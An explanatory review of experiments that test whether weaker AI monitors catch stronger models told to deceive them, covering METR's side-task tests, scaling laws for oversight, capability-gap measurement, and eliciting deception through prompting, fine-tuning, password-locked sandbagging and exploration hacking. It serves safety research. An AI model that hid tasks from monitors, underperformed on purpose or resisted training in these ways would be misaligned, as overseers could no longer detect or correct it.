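# Testing AI Oversight by Pairing a Strong Deceiving Model with a Weaker Overseer

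## Why a strong model is paired with a weaker overseer

AI oversight is the checking of an AI system's work, by people or by other AI systems, to catch errors and misconduct before they do harm. AI models now do much of this checking because people don't have time to read everything an agent produces. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and reading web pages. A second model, called a monitor, reads the record of the agent's work and flags anything suspicious. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, AI companies, governments and outside organisations already use monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

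This arrangement is sensible when the agent makes honest mistakes, but oversight gets harder when the agent might be working against the people who run it. A developer with that worry about its most capable model cannot simply have a second copy check the first, because the copy might cover for the original. The developer instead uses a model it has better reason to trust, which is usually a weaker one. Researchers test whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one that is trying to deceive it. They instruct or train a strong model, the deceiver, to do something it should not do, and they give a weaker model, the overseer, the job of noticing. An overseer that reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of an agent's run, is also called a monitor.

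Developers most want to know about a pair that does not exist yet: a future model stronger than any available now, and whichever model they will by then consider safe. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that the main obstacle to experiments on oversight is that current systems differ in many important ways from the ones that worry researchers. Researchers therefore usually test a stronger existing model against a weaker one and extrapolate the result to a later pair.

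Developers have to plan their monitoring before dangerous models arrive. Paired tests can help them judge which safeguards they need and how cheaply they can get them, and METR had this use in mind in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A developer could also wait and test the new model itself once it has finished training. Some safety researchers expect developers to rely mainly on this kind of direct measurement when dangerous models arrive.

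### Why the overseer is weak by design

The case for a weak overseer rests on an argument that safety researchers set out in 2023. A developer may want to know whether a model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well under observation while pursuing aims of its own. Asking the model doesn't help, because a good schemer would give the same answers as an honest model. But the developer can test whether the model is capable of scheming. To scheme well, a model needs some skill at strategy and a fair knowledge of its own situation, such as how much of its output people read before that output takes effect. The developer can write test questions on both, train the model to answer them as well as it can, and score the answers. If the model still fails, it is very unlikely to be scheming successfully.

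The more capable a model is, the less confidence this exam can give that it is harmless, so the models that end up trusted are the weak ones. Researchers call a model trusted when they judge it unlikely to be scheming against its developers, and untrusted when they cannot rule this out. A model with good intentions is still untrusted if it is capable enough to have hidden bad ones. Trusted models are also cheap to run, so they can read everything, whereas people, who are also trusted, are slow and expensive.

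The argument for a weaker overseer holds only while capability tests remain the best available evidence that a model can be trusted. If someone found a reliable way to establish that a strong model was not scheming, that model could do the overseeing and the weak one would no longer be needed. The tests also made more sense for models that had to scheme without extended reasoning. A model that can reason at length in a form nobody else can read might plan much better than its scores suggest, and the tests would then wrongly place some models in the trusted group.

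### One test from start to finish

METR's experiment is a convenient example because it is simple. The agent receives a main task, such as looking up the vote count in an Austrian election or working through a machine-learning exercise. In the deceptive runs, it also receives a side task, which it must try to complete without alerting the monitor. METR wrote nine side tasks, which range from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing a software package with a known security hole. Most of them are harmless. They stand in for sabotage, on the reasoning that secretly doing a small unrelated job takes some of the same skills. In the innocent runs, the agent does only the main task.

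The monitor then gets the main task and the transcript, but not the side-task instruction. METR prompts it to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent was pursuing anything other than its assignment. METR picks a threshold and flags every run that scores above it.

Larger exercises divide the people into teams as well as the models. A red team takes the deceiving model's side and looks for the best way to fool the overseer, while a blue team designs and runs the oversight. METR's early version had little of this rivalry because METR had not yet worked on getting the best performance out of either the agents or the monitors.

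Suppose the monitor reads 100 deceptive runs and 100 innocent ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 70 of the deceptive runs and 5 of the innocent ones. Its catch rate, the share of deceptive runs it flags, is 70%, and its false positive rate, the share of innocent runs it flags, is 5%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, it might flag 85 deceptive runs and 20 innocent ones. The catch rate is higher, but the monitor is no better at telling deceptive runs from innocent ones. A monitor that flagged all 200 runs would have a catch rate of 100% but would be useless, because it would also flag every innocent run.

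A catch rate means little without the false positive rate, so a fair comparison between pairs has to hold the false positive rate constant. METR does this by setting a separate threshold for each pairing of agent and monitor, so that the monitor flags 5% of that agent's innocent runs. With 120 innocent runs, the threshold depends on about six of them. Even a 5% false positive rate may be too high for daily use. If 10 runs in 10,000 are deceptive, a monitor with a 70% catch rate catches 7 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

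METR's own headline figure, "percent uncaught", is slightly different. It is the percentage of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor fails to flag it. This doesn't equal 100 minus the catch rate, because agents don't always complete the side task. GPT-5, the most capable agent in the experiment, failed its side task in 9% of runs, and some agents sometimes refused theirs. If an agent completes 90 side tasks out of 100 and the monitor flags 60 of those 90 runs, then 30% of all runs are uncaught. When the monitors could not see GPT-5's reasoning, they caught on average 52% of its successful attempts, a figure that METR corrected in July 2026.

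### Where the design came from

The paired test grew out of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that still work once the systems are better at the task than their supervisors. The early experiments used human supervisors. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design known as sandwiching, in which the model's ability on a task lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts evaluate the result only at the end. This puts the non-experts in a position everyone may be in later, supervising a model more capable than they are, but the experts can tell when the non-experts have gone wrong.

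Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using answer keys in place of experts. They had ten participants answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

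Experiments with people take weeks to set up, and replacing the human non-expert with a weaker model cuts this to hours. But if the two models differ only in capability and both are trying to help, the weaker one's best strategy is to hand over the task and accept whatever comes back, which leaves nothing to oversee. Experimenters therefore have to create a conflict by giving the strong model a hidden aim.

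*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) paired models without any such conflict. It trained strong models on answers from weak ones, which stood in for humans supervising a superhuman system, and the strong models generally outperformed the weak ones. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and Roger, 2023) added an adversary, pairing GPT-4 as the untrusted model with GPT-3.5 as the trusted one.

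Burns and colleagues pointed out that a practical advantage of using only models is that any weak model can be paired with any strong one. An experimenter can test many pairs, with small or large gaps in capability, and look for a regular relation between the size of the gap and the result.

### The relative-gap claim and its rival

A relation of that kind is useful for planning only if it also holds for models that nobody has built yet. The relative-gap claim is that results depend only on the capability gap, the distance between deceiver and overseer on some stated scale. If so, a pair of today's models can stand in for any later pair with the same gap. The rival claim is that some results also depend on the capability level, meaning where the pair as a whole stands on that scale.

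One such scale is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a deceiver with a two-hour horizon might be paired with an overseer with a 30-minute horizon, giving a catch rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 5%. If the developer later replaces them with models whose horizons are 32 hours and 8 hours, the ratio is still four to one, so the relative-gap claim predicts a catch rate of 70% again. The rival claim predicts that the rate may well change, rising if stronger models improve faster at detection than at deception and falling if they improve faster at deception.

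METR found some support for the relative-gap claim. When the monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the two horizons "seems predictive" of how often an agent got its side task past the monitor. This is encouraging but not decisive, because METR had only six main tasks and the agents seldom tried anything clever. Also, under both claims, a deceiver should do better as its lead over the overseer grows, so telling the claims apart requires comparing pairs that have the same gap at different levels.

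A model of the contest by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, makes the disagreement exact. They had AI models play four oversight games against each other and rated them with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. Each model has a general Elo for its overall capability and a domain Elo for its skill in one role of one game. If the deceiver's domain Elo is D and the overseer's is O, the overseer's chance of winning is

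1 / (1 + 10^((D − O)/400)).

Over the middle of the range, they model domain Elo as rising in a straight line with general Elo. Write g for the overseer's general Elo and Δ for the gap, so that the deceiver's general Elo is g + Δ. Then O = a + m·g and D = b + n·(g + Δ), where m and n are the slopes for the two roles, and a and b are constants of the game. Subtracting one from the other gives

D − O = (b − a) + n·Δ + (n − m)·g.

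The last term depends on the level of general Elo, and it is zero only when the slopes are equal. If an overseer wins half its games and both models then gain 400 points of general Elo, the overseer still wins half when the slopes are equal. But if the deceiver's slope is 1 and the overseer's is 0.5, the deceiver's Elo in the game rises 200 points more than the overseer's. The overseer's chance of winning then drops to about 24%, even though the gap in general Elo is unchanged.

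The slopes that Engels and colleagues measured were unequal. The overseer's slope was steeper in Mafia, a party game about hidden identities, while the deceiver's was steeper in a game of planting and finding hidden faults in code. According to these fits, as models improve, a constant capability gap gets easier for the overseer in Mafia and harder in the code game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the study as treating success as a function of the capability gap, but the study's formula needs both models' capabilities, and the gap alone is enough only in a special case.

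The level may also matter in ways that no rating captures. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from the 2022 experiment with human participants. On the exam questions, participants who conversed with the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. This is consistent with participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the assistant. Some of their success probably came from knowing things the assistant did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. This suggests that an overseer can succeed for reasons that won't last, although the gap was not constant in this case, since the models got stronger while the people stayed the same.

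The material that the overseer reads may also change. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, mentions reasons to expect this text to become harder to monitor over time, such as training that rewards brevity. Burns and colleagues added that today's strong models learned from text by people who could already do the tasks in question, which may make the models' abilities unusually easy to draw out. They also noted that nobody yet knows how developers will build superhuman models.

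If a level effect makes the catch rate drift steadily as models improve, a developer can measure the drift across several generations and correct for it. A level effect that appears only once models acquire some new ability is much harder to handle, because the developer cannot detect it by testing pairs below that point.

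## Choosing the two models and measuring the gap

To compare pairs that have the same gap at different levels, an experimenter needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal differences in capability. Differences in score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, don't work well for this. Suppose an overseer scores 60% and its deceiver 80%, while a later overseer scores 80% and its deceiver 100%. Both gaps are 20 percentage points, but the later deceiver might be slightly or enormously better than its overseer, and the benchmark has no questions hard enough to show which.

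Differences in percentage points are misleading well before a model reaches 100%. Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, give a better comparison. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5, and a score of 80% means odds of 4, which is 2.67 times as high. Multiplying by 2.67 again gives odds of 10.67, or a score of 91.4%. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the odds, so that equal ratios become equal distances. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the steps from 60% to 80% and from 80% to 91.4% both have a length of 0.98. On this scale, the gap between 98% and 99% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 67%.

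Some real results follow this pattern closely. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 2-7B scored 17% and Llama 2-34B scored 42%, a difference of 25 points. Mixtral 8x7B scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 91%, a difference of 17 points. In log-odds, both differences are about 1.27.

Log-odds on a single benchmark are easy to compute, and they suit an experiment in which the benchmark resembles the overseer's job. But near 0% or 100%, one or two questions can change the log-odds a lot. Benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with capability, so a gap of 1.27 on GSM8K does not represent the same difference in capability as 1.27 on another benchmark. According to Epoch, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. A gap measured on one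 benchmark today may therefore not be comparable with the gap between a pair of models three years from now.

### Ratings from human votes

Elo ratings have no ceiling. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the votes determine each model's rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes, and a model rated 400 points above should win about 91%. Elo is also a log-odds scale, since each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

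The votes cover open-ended requests that most benchmarks leave out, but they measure what visitors like. A pleasant tone or a clear layout can win votes, and on a hard problem many visitors can't tell which answer is right. Two models with similar vote scores could therefore differ widely in their ability to plant a fault in code or find one.

Arena ratings are also hard to convert to other scales. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, found only 53 models that were both on Chatbot Arena and in Epoch's data. The audit converted its cut-off for gap size to the Arena scale by taking the value at the same percentile of its collection of papers, which was 94.7 Elo points. Matching percentiles is reasonable when no formula connects two scales, but a different collection of papers would give a different conversion.

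### The ratio of two time horizons

A time horizon has a more concrete meaning, because it is a length of human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original paper on the measure, METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran models on the same ones. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes people time t, the curve is

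log-odds of success = β · (ln h − ln t),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50%. If two models have horizons h₁ and h₂ and the same β, the difference between their log-odds on any task is

β · (ln h₁ − ln h₂) = β · ln(h₁ / h₂).

The length of the task drops out, leaving only the ratio of the horizons. This ratio is a difference on a log scale, so it is convenient to count it in doublings. A four-to-one ratio is two doublings, whether the horizons are 120 and 30 minutes or 32 and 8 hours.

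The ratio is hard to measure precisely. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less for comparisons between models. A measured ratio of 4 could therefore be anything from a little over 2 to a little under 8. In a later analysis, METR (2026) also found that fitting reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. If that correction applied in full to a new deceiver and not at all to an older overseer, a ratio of 4 would shrink to 2.6.

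METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The version of the task suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or longer, and none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. So nobody can yet properly measure a deceiver with a 32-hour horizon. If the deceiver's horizon is to be four times the overseer's, an experimenter can be confident of the ratio only when the overseer's horizon is no longer than about four hours.

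### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers a much wider range of models. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the results to the formula

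log-odds of the expected score = α_b · (C_m − D_b).

The index can compare two models with no benchmarks in common if a third model shares a benchmark with each of them. It can therefore compare models from different years, even after the older benchmarks have saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power.

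Subtracting one model's equation from another's removes D_b and leaves α_b · (C₁ − C₂). A fixed gap in ECI therefore predicts a fixed gap in log-odds on a given benchmark, however capable the two models are. Testing the relative-gap claim requires this property. The property holds for the fitted curves, but actual scores can be far from those curves. On a mock mathematics competition in Epoch's data, GPT-4 scored 1% and o1 scored 73%, while Kimi K2 scored 33% and GPT-5 scored 87%. Both pairs were 15.1 points apart in that edition of the index, but the gap in log-odds was 5.6 for the first pair and only 2.6 for the second. Part of this discrepancy is probably because a score of 1% is a poor measurement.

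The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It warns that other quantities need not rise in step with the index, but gives a rough conversion to METR's time horizon, which doubled about once for every 5 points when the index was new. At that rate, a fourfold difference in time horizon is about 10 points, and a 17-point gap is a 10- to 11-fold difference.

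The ECI shares the faults of its benchmarks, and developers can train models to do well on those benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. The gap between an open-weight overseer and a proprietary deceiver may therefore be wider than their ECI scores suggest. The ECI is still the best of these scales for comparing pairs several years apart, because it has no ceiling and covers models from early 2023 onwards. The ratio of time horizons is a useful second measure when both models fall within METR's reliable range.

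### The same gap at different levels

In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, GPT-4 had an ECI of 126.2 and o1 had 142.7, a gap of about 17 points. GPT-5 was at 150, and Epoch later placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, also 17 points higher. Both pairs have about the same gap, but GPT-5, the overseer in the later pair, is more capable than o1, the deceiver in the earlier one. If the relative-gap claim is right, GPT-5 should catch Astra as often as GPT-4 catches o1, at the same false positive rate.

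Other models in Epoch's table also form pairs with this gap:

| Overseer (ECI) | Deceiver (ECI) | Gap | Midpoint of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | o1 (142.7) | 16.5 | 134.4 |
| o1-mini (136.6) | GPT-5.2 (153.3) | 16.7 | 145.0 |
| GPT-5 mini (145.9) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 16.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5 (150) | GPT-6 Astra (167) | 17 | 158.5 |

Astra's score comes from a later edition of the index than the others. Epoch refits all the scores together as results come in, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. GPT-4's score was 125.7 in an earlier edition. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead, ProPakistani, a news site, reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7, but the gap between them had hardly changed. Taking both scores from the same edition avoids most of this problem.

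The statistical uncertainty is larger than the differences between editions. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. If the two errors are independent, the true gap could be from about 12 to 22 points, or a horizon ratio of roughly 5 to 21. Two pairs with the same estimated gap could therefore produce different catch rates because their real gaps differ. Testing several pairs at each level would reduce this risk.

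A model's settings can also change the gap. In an earlier edition of Epoch's ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a large reasoning budget. That difference is more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and o1. The gap between two models' Epoch scores applies to the experiment only if both run with the settings Epoch rated.

Unlike GPT-4, o1 was trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which made it one of the first reasoning models. In the other three pairs, both models are reasoning models. If the catch rate changed between GPT-4's pair and the later ones, the cause might be the level or the later overseers' ability to reason.

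Restricting the comparison to reasoning models removes this confusion but leaves less room to vary the level. In the September table, these models range from about 134 to 162.5. A pair with a 17-point gap can move up only about 11 points before its deceiver reaches the top of the range, while a pair with an 8-point gap can move up about 20. An effect of level is therefore easiest to look for in pairs with narrow gaps, although developers worry more about wide ones.

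### How large a gap to simulate

The right gap depends on how far the trusted model will lag behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day). Epoch AI's September analysis found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and its earlier analysis found a gain of about 15 points a year since April 2024. A one-year lag therefore implies a gap of about 15 points, and a two-year lag implies about 30.

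Existing models fit these figures well. o3-pro came out in June 2025 with an ECI of 147.5, and Claude Fable 5 came out almost exactly a year later with 162.5, a gap of 15 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is 32.5 points below Fable 5. A developer can simulate a lag of one or two years by using o3-pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to oversee Fable 5.

Converting these gaps into time horizons is riskier. At 5 points per doubling, a one-year lag means a time-horizon ratio of 8 to 1, and a two-year lag means 64 to 1. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make those ratios only about 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. The paper also noted that progress might have sped up since 2024, so the larger ratios are probably more accurate for recent models. If an experimenter writes only "two years behind", the reader can't tell whether the ratio is closer to 11 to 1 or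 64 to 1.

The projection assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, but that pace has changed before. Epoch estimates that the frontier gained only about 8 points a year before April 2024, and a return to that rate would cut a two-year gap to about 16 points. Individual models also score above or below the trend. GPT-5.2 Pro set a new high in December 2025, with an ECI of 155.1. Epoch's trend reaches 169.1 a year later, a gap of 14 points. The 90% prediction interval for the next leading model runs from 165.5 to 175.4, so the one-year gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 points.

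The projection also assumes that the overseer was a frontier model when it came out. A developer who wants to monitor everything may prefer a smaller, cheaper model. GPT-5 mini came out on the same day as GPT-5 and scored 4 points lower, which is equivalent to more than three months of extra lag. The gap also widens if the deceiver is an internal model more capable than any the developer has released.

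The assumption of a constant lag is more doubtful. If developers continue to trust models mainly because they fail tests of the skills needed for scheming, trusted models will stay below a roughly fixed level of capability while the frontier advances. The gap would then be about 15 points after one year, 30 after two and 45 after three, so no single gap would represent the future. The lag would stay constant only if developers kept finding ways to trust more capable models. Nobody knows whether they will, so testing a range of gaps is safer than choosing one.

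The relevant gap may also be growing more slowly than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have focused their training on these fields, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with tight limits on attempts, showed no speed-up, although Epoch had little early data for it. Skills such as guessing what an overseer will find suspicious might be improving more slowly than the index rises.

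### Why one number may not describe a pair

The argument for measuring the gap with a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But these correlations describe a large group of models, some far better than others at almost everything, so they are a weaker guide to how two particular models compare.

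For example, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their general ECI predicts, and worse on mathematics. If a Claude model oversees a stronger model without this pattern, the gap between them is smaller than their general ECI scores suggest when the work is code, and larger when it is mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity on the same scale, so an experimenter can state the gap in the field where the overseer will work. These scores don't directly measure how well a model deceives or detects deception, so they are only a proxy for the gap in those abilities.

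Uneven skills affect the ratio between two models' time horizons only when the models are uneven in different ways. According to METR's note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a web page, than for software tasks. The ratio stays the same if both models' horizons are 50 times shorter. But if only one of the models was trained for visual computer use, an experimenter can learn very little about the gap there from a ratio measured on software tasks.

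Two models can also match in skill and differ in their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of this called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement is the probability that both would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

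CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each put an average probability of 70% on the right answer to questions with four options. Independent models would both pick the right option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the same wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, so chance agreement is 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

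Goel and colleagues then tested whether models give higher marks to answers from models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked as right, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arose because the judges were fairly accurate, so the models most like them also tended to be right more often. After a correction for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

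A likely explanation is that a judge overlooks errors it would have made itself. The effect was larger for small judges, which is worrying because trusted overseers tend to be small. However, the models in this experiment answered honestly. A deceiver plants faults on purpose, so an overseer's ability to spot them may depend on things other than whether it would have made the same mistakes.

The most direct evidence that a gap can't fully describe a pair comes from Goel and colleagues' experiment on weak-to-strong training, a method from Burns and colleagues in which a strong model learns from a weak model's answers. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The strong model gained more when its errors differed from the weak model's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the gap in accuracy reduced the correlation to −0.35, so among pairs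 with the same gap, the strong model still tended to gain less when the two models were more alike. The effect is modest, the setting didn't involve deception, and the result is only a correlation. Establishing cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

Similarity might also make the catch rate depend on how capable both models are. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the same is true of pairs with a wide gap, the overseer in a more capable pair would share more of the deceiver's blind spots, and the catch rate could fall even if the ECI gap stayed the same. The trend may not hold for newer agents doing long tasks, because the study used multiple-choice questions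 and openly available models from early 2025 or before.

Lineage therefore matters as well as capability when choosing the models. In the table of equal gaps, three of the pairs come entirely from OpenAI, while GPT-5 mini and Claude Fable 5 come from different developers and may have less similar blind spots. A developer that plans to monitor its new model with one of its own older models should test pairs from a single developer, because a mixed pair might give too favourable a result. Calculating CAPA for each pair requires only the two models' answers to a common set of multiple-choice questions, so an experimenter can report it next to the gap with little extra work.

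## Getting the strong model to deceive as well as it can

Claude Fable 5 is 15 points above o3-pro on the ECI capability scale, but that gap describes what the two models can do at their best. If Fable 5 refuses to deceive, tries half-heartedly or has no practice at deception, o3-pro faces a weaker opponent than the gap suggests and looks like a better overseer than it is.

The Elo formula from Engels and colleagues illustrates how much the deceiver's prompt can matter. Suppose the deceiver's domain Elo at full effort is 200 points above the overseer's, so the overseer wins 24% of games. If a poor prompt lowers the deceiver's Elo by 150 points, the overseer wins 43%.

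Refusals are easy to see, and METR could count them in its experiment. A half-hearted attempt is harder to recognise, because a clumsy run looks much the same whether the model couldn't do better or didn't try. The model probably also lacks practice at deception. Developers train their models to be honest, so a model's skill at deception may lag behind its general capability, whereas a future model that schemes might have both a motive and some practice.

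If every deceiver fell short by the same 150 points, all the catch rates would be too high, but an experimenter could still compare one pair with another. The comparison fails if the shortfall changes between generations. If newer models hold back more than older ones, the catch rate will rise with capability level even when the gap between deceiver and overseer stays the same. The experimenter would then mistake the result of poor elicitation for an effect of capability level.

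### Prompts, training, practice and people

Prompting is the easiest way to get a model to deceive. It works even on models that the experimenter can reach only through a company's interface, and it does not change the model that Epoch rated. METR used prompting, as did Engels and colleagues in their four oversight games. The main risk is that a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another.

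*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) ran into this problem on a different task, asking models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. An earlier study had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. This fixed set understated some other models' ability by up to 0.08 AUROC.

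Li and colleagues instead chose questions separately for each model. They tried every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20 on a small set of transcripts, then checked the best combination on other transcripts. Scores levelled off at about five to seven questions, which gave them a reason to stop adding more. A red team could similarly give every deceiver the same budget for writing prompts, rather than the same prompt, and continue until new prompts no longer improve deception on fresh tasks.

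Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples, can bring out ability that prompts miss. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a contest between two teams. A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two of them performed below their ability on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. A blue team of similar size didn't know which two these were. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more with training allowed.

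Prompting didn't reliably recover the hidden ability. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both models, although for one of them the researchers found this only after the game. Training on demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. For a paired test, this suggests training the deceiver on the kind of deception the test will measure, not on deception in general.

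Fine-tuning requires demonstrations, which Taylor and colleagues took from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones they were training. When the deceiver is already the strongest model available, people have to write the demonstrations, or the red team has to collect the deceiver's own successful attempts. The result may also overstate how well fine-tuning works, because password-locked ability may be easier to recover than ability a model hides to pursue its own goals. Both underperforming models also came from the same base model.

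Fine-tuning can also weaken the deceiver. In the same contest, the red team gave two harmless models odd habits of speech, and their scores on a hacking test fell by about ten percentage points. An experimenter who fine-tunes a deceiver therefore has to measure its general capability again, because the published score describes the model before fine-tuning. Training can teach skills as well as reveal them, and it raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding any ability. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* recommends a wide range of tasks, with training examples clearly separate from test examples, so that a model can't succeed by memorising a few patterns.

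Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, because it strengthens whatever the model tries that earns a reward. But it can't strengthen behaviour that the model never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to avoid trying the successful actions. The models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while doing as well as before on related ones. The researchers had trained this resistance in, so the result shows only that such resistance is possible. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting what they try when they know enough about their training.

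Giving the deceiver more attempts takes only computing time, but it can easily inflate the measured success rate. Suppose 30% of a deceiver's attempts get past the overseer. If the attempts are independent and the red team keeps the best of five, the success rate rises to 83%. A real deceiver wouldn't know the overseer's verdict in advance, and it might not get another attempt after a failure. It makes sense to let the deceiver use extra attempts to practice on separate tasks, but every scored run should count once.

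People can also help by writing a plan for the deceiver. This is the most expensive option, and it can hide the relation the experiment is meant to find between the deceiver's strength and its results. If a weak deceiver and a strong one follow the same human plan, their results will differ less than if each had made its own, and the deceiver's slope, in the terms of Engels and colleagues, will look too shallow. Human help is therefore better for finding out how badly one pair could fail than for comparing pairs.

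### Strong students of weak teachers

Some researchers have looked for deception that the model wasn't asked to produce. The best-known early attempt is *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which built on Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong training to examine whether the strong model would go wrong mainly where its weak teacher lacked knowledge.

In the first experiments, models had to pick the more harmless of two answers. The teachers came from the 2019 GPT-2 family, and the students were larger GPT-2 models and two models from Meta's OPT family. Each teacher learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled 4,000 more for its student. Yang and colleagues trained each student both on these labels alone and with a second, conflicting goal. In one version, training rewarded the student for leaning further towards the harmful answer whenever it already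 leaned that way. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 examples that favoured the more helpful answer.

The conflict made the student fail on some questions that it had answered correctly without it. Yang and colleagues call this loss the conflict tax. They then asked how much of it fell on questions that the strong model knew and the weak model didn't:

deception score = lost questions that only the strong model knows / all lost questions.

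A model counts as knowing the answer to a question if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer with at least 0.75 confidence. If the conflict makes a student miss 200 questions it would otherwise get right, and only the strong model knows the answers to 60 of them, the score is 0.3.

All the scores in these experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. With the same teacher, the score rose as the student became stronger, and with the same student, it fell as the teacher became stronger. The pattern held in later experiments with Mistral and Llama 3 models, in which the teacher passed on only its choices, not its confidence. It also held when the researchers changed the 0.75 threshold.

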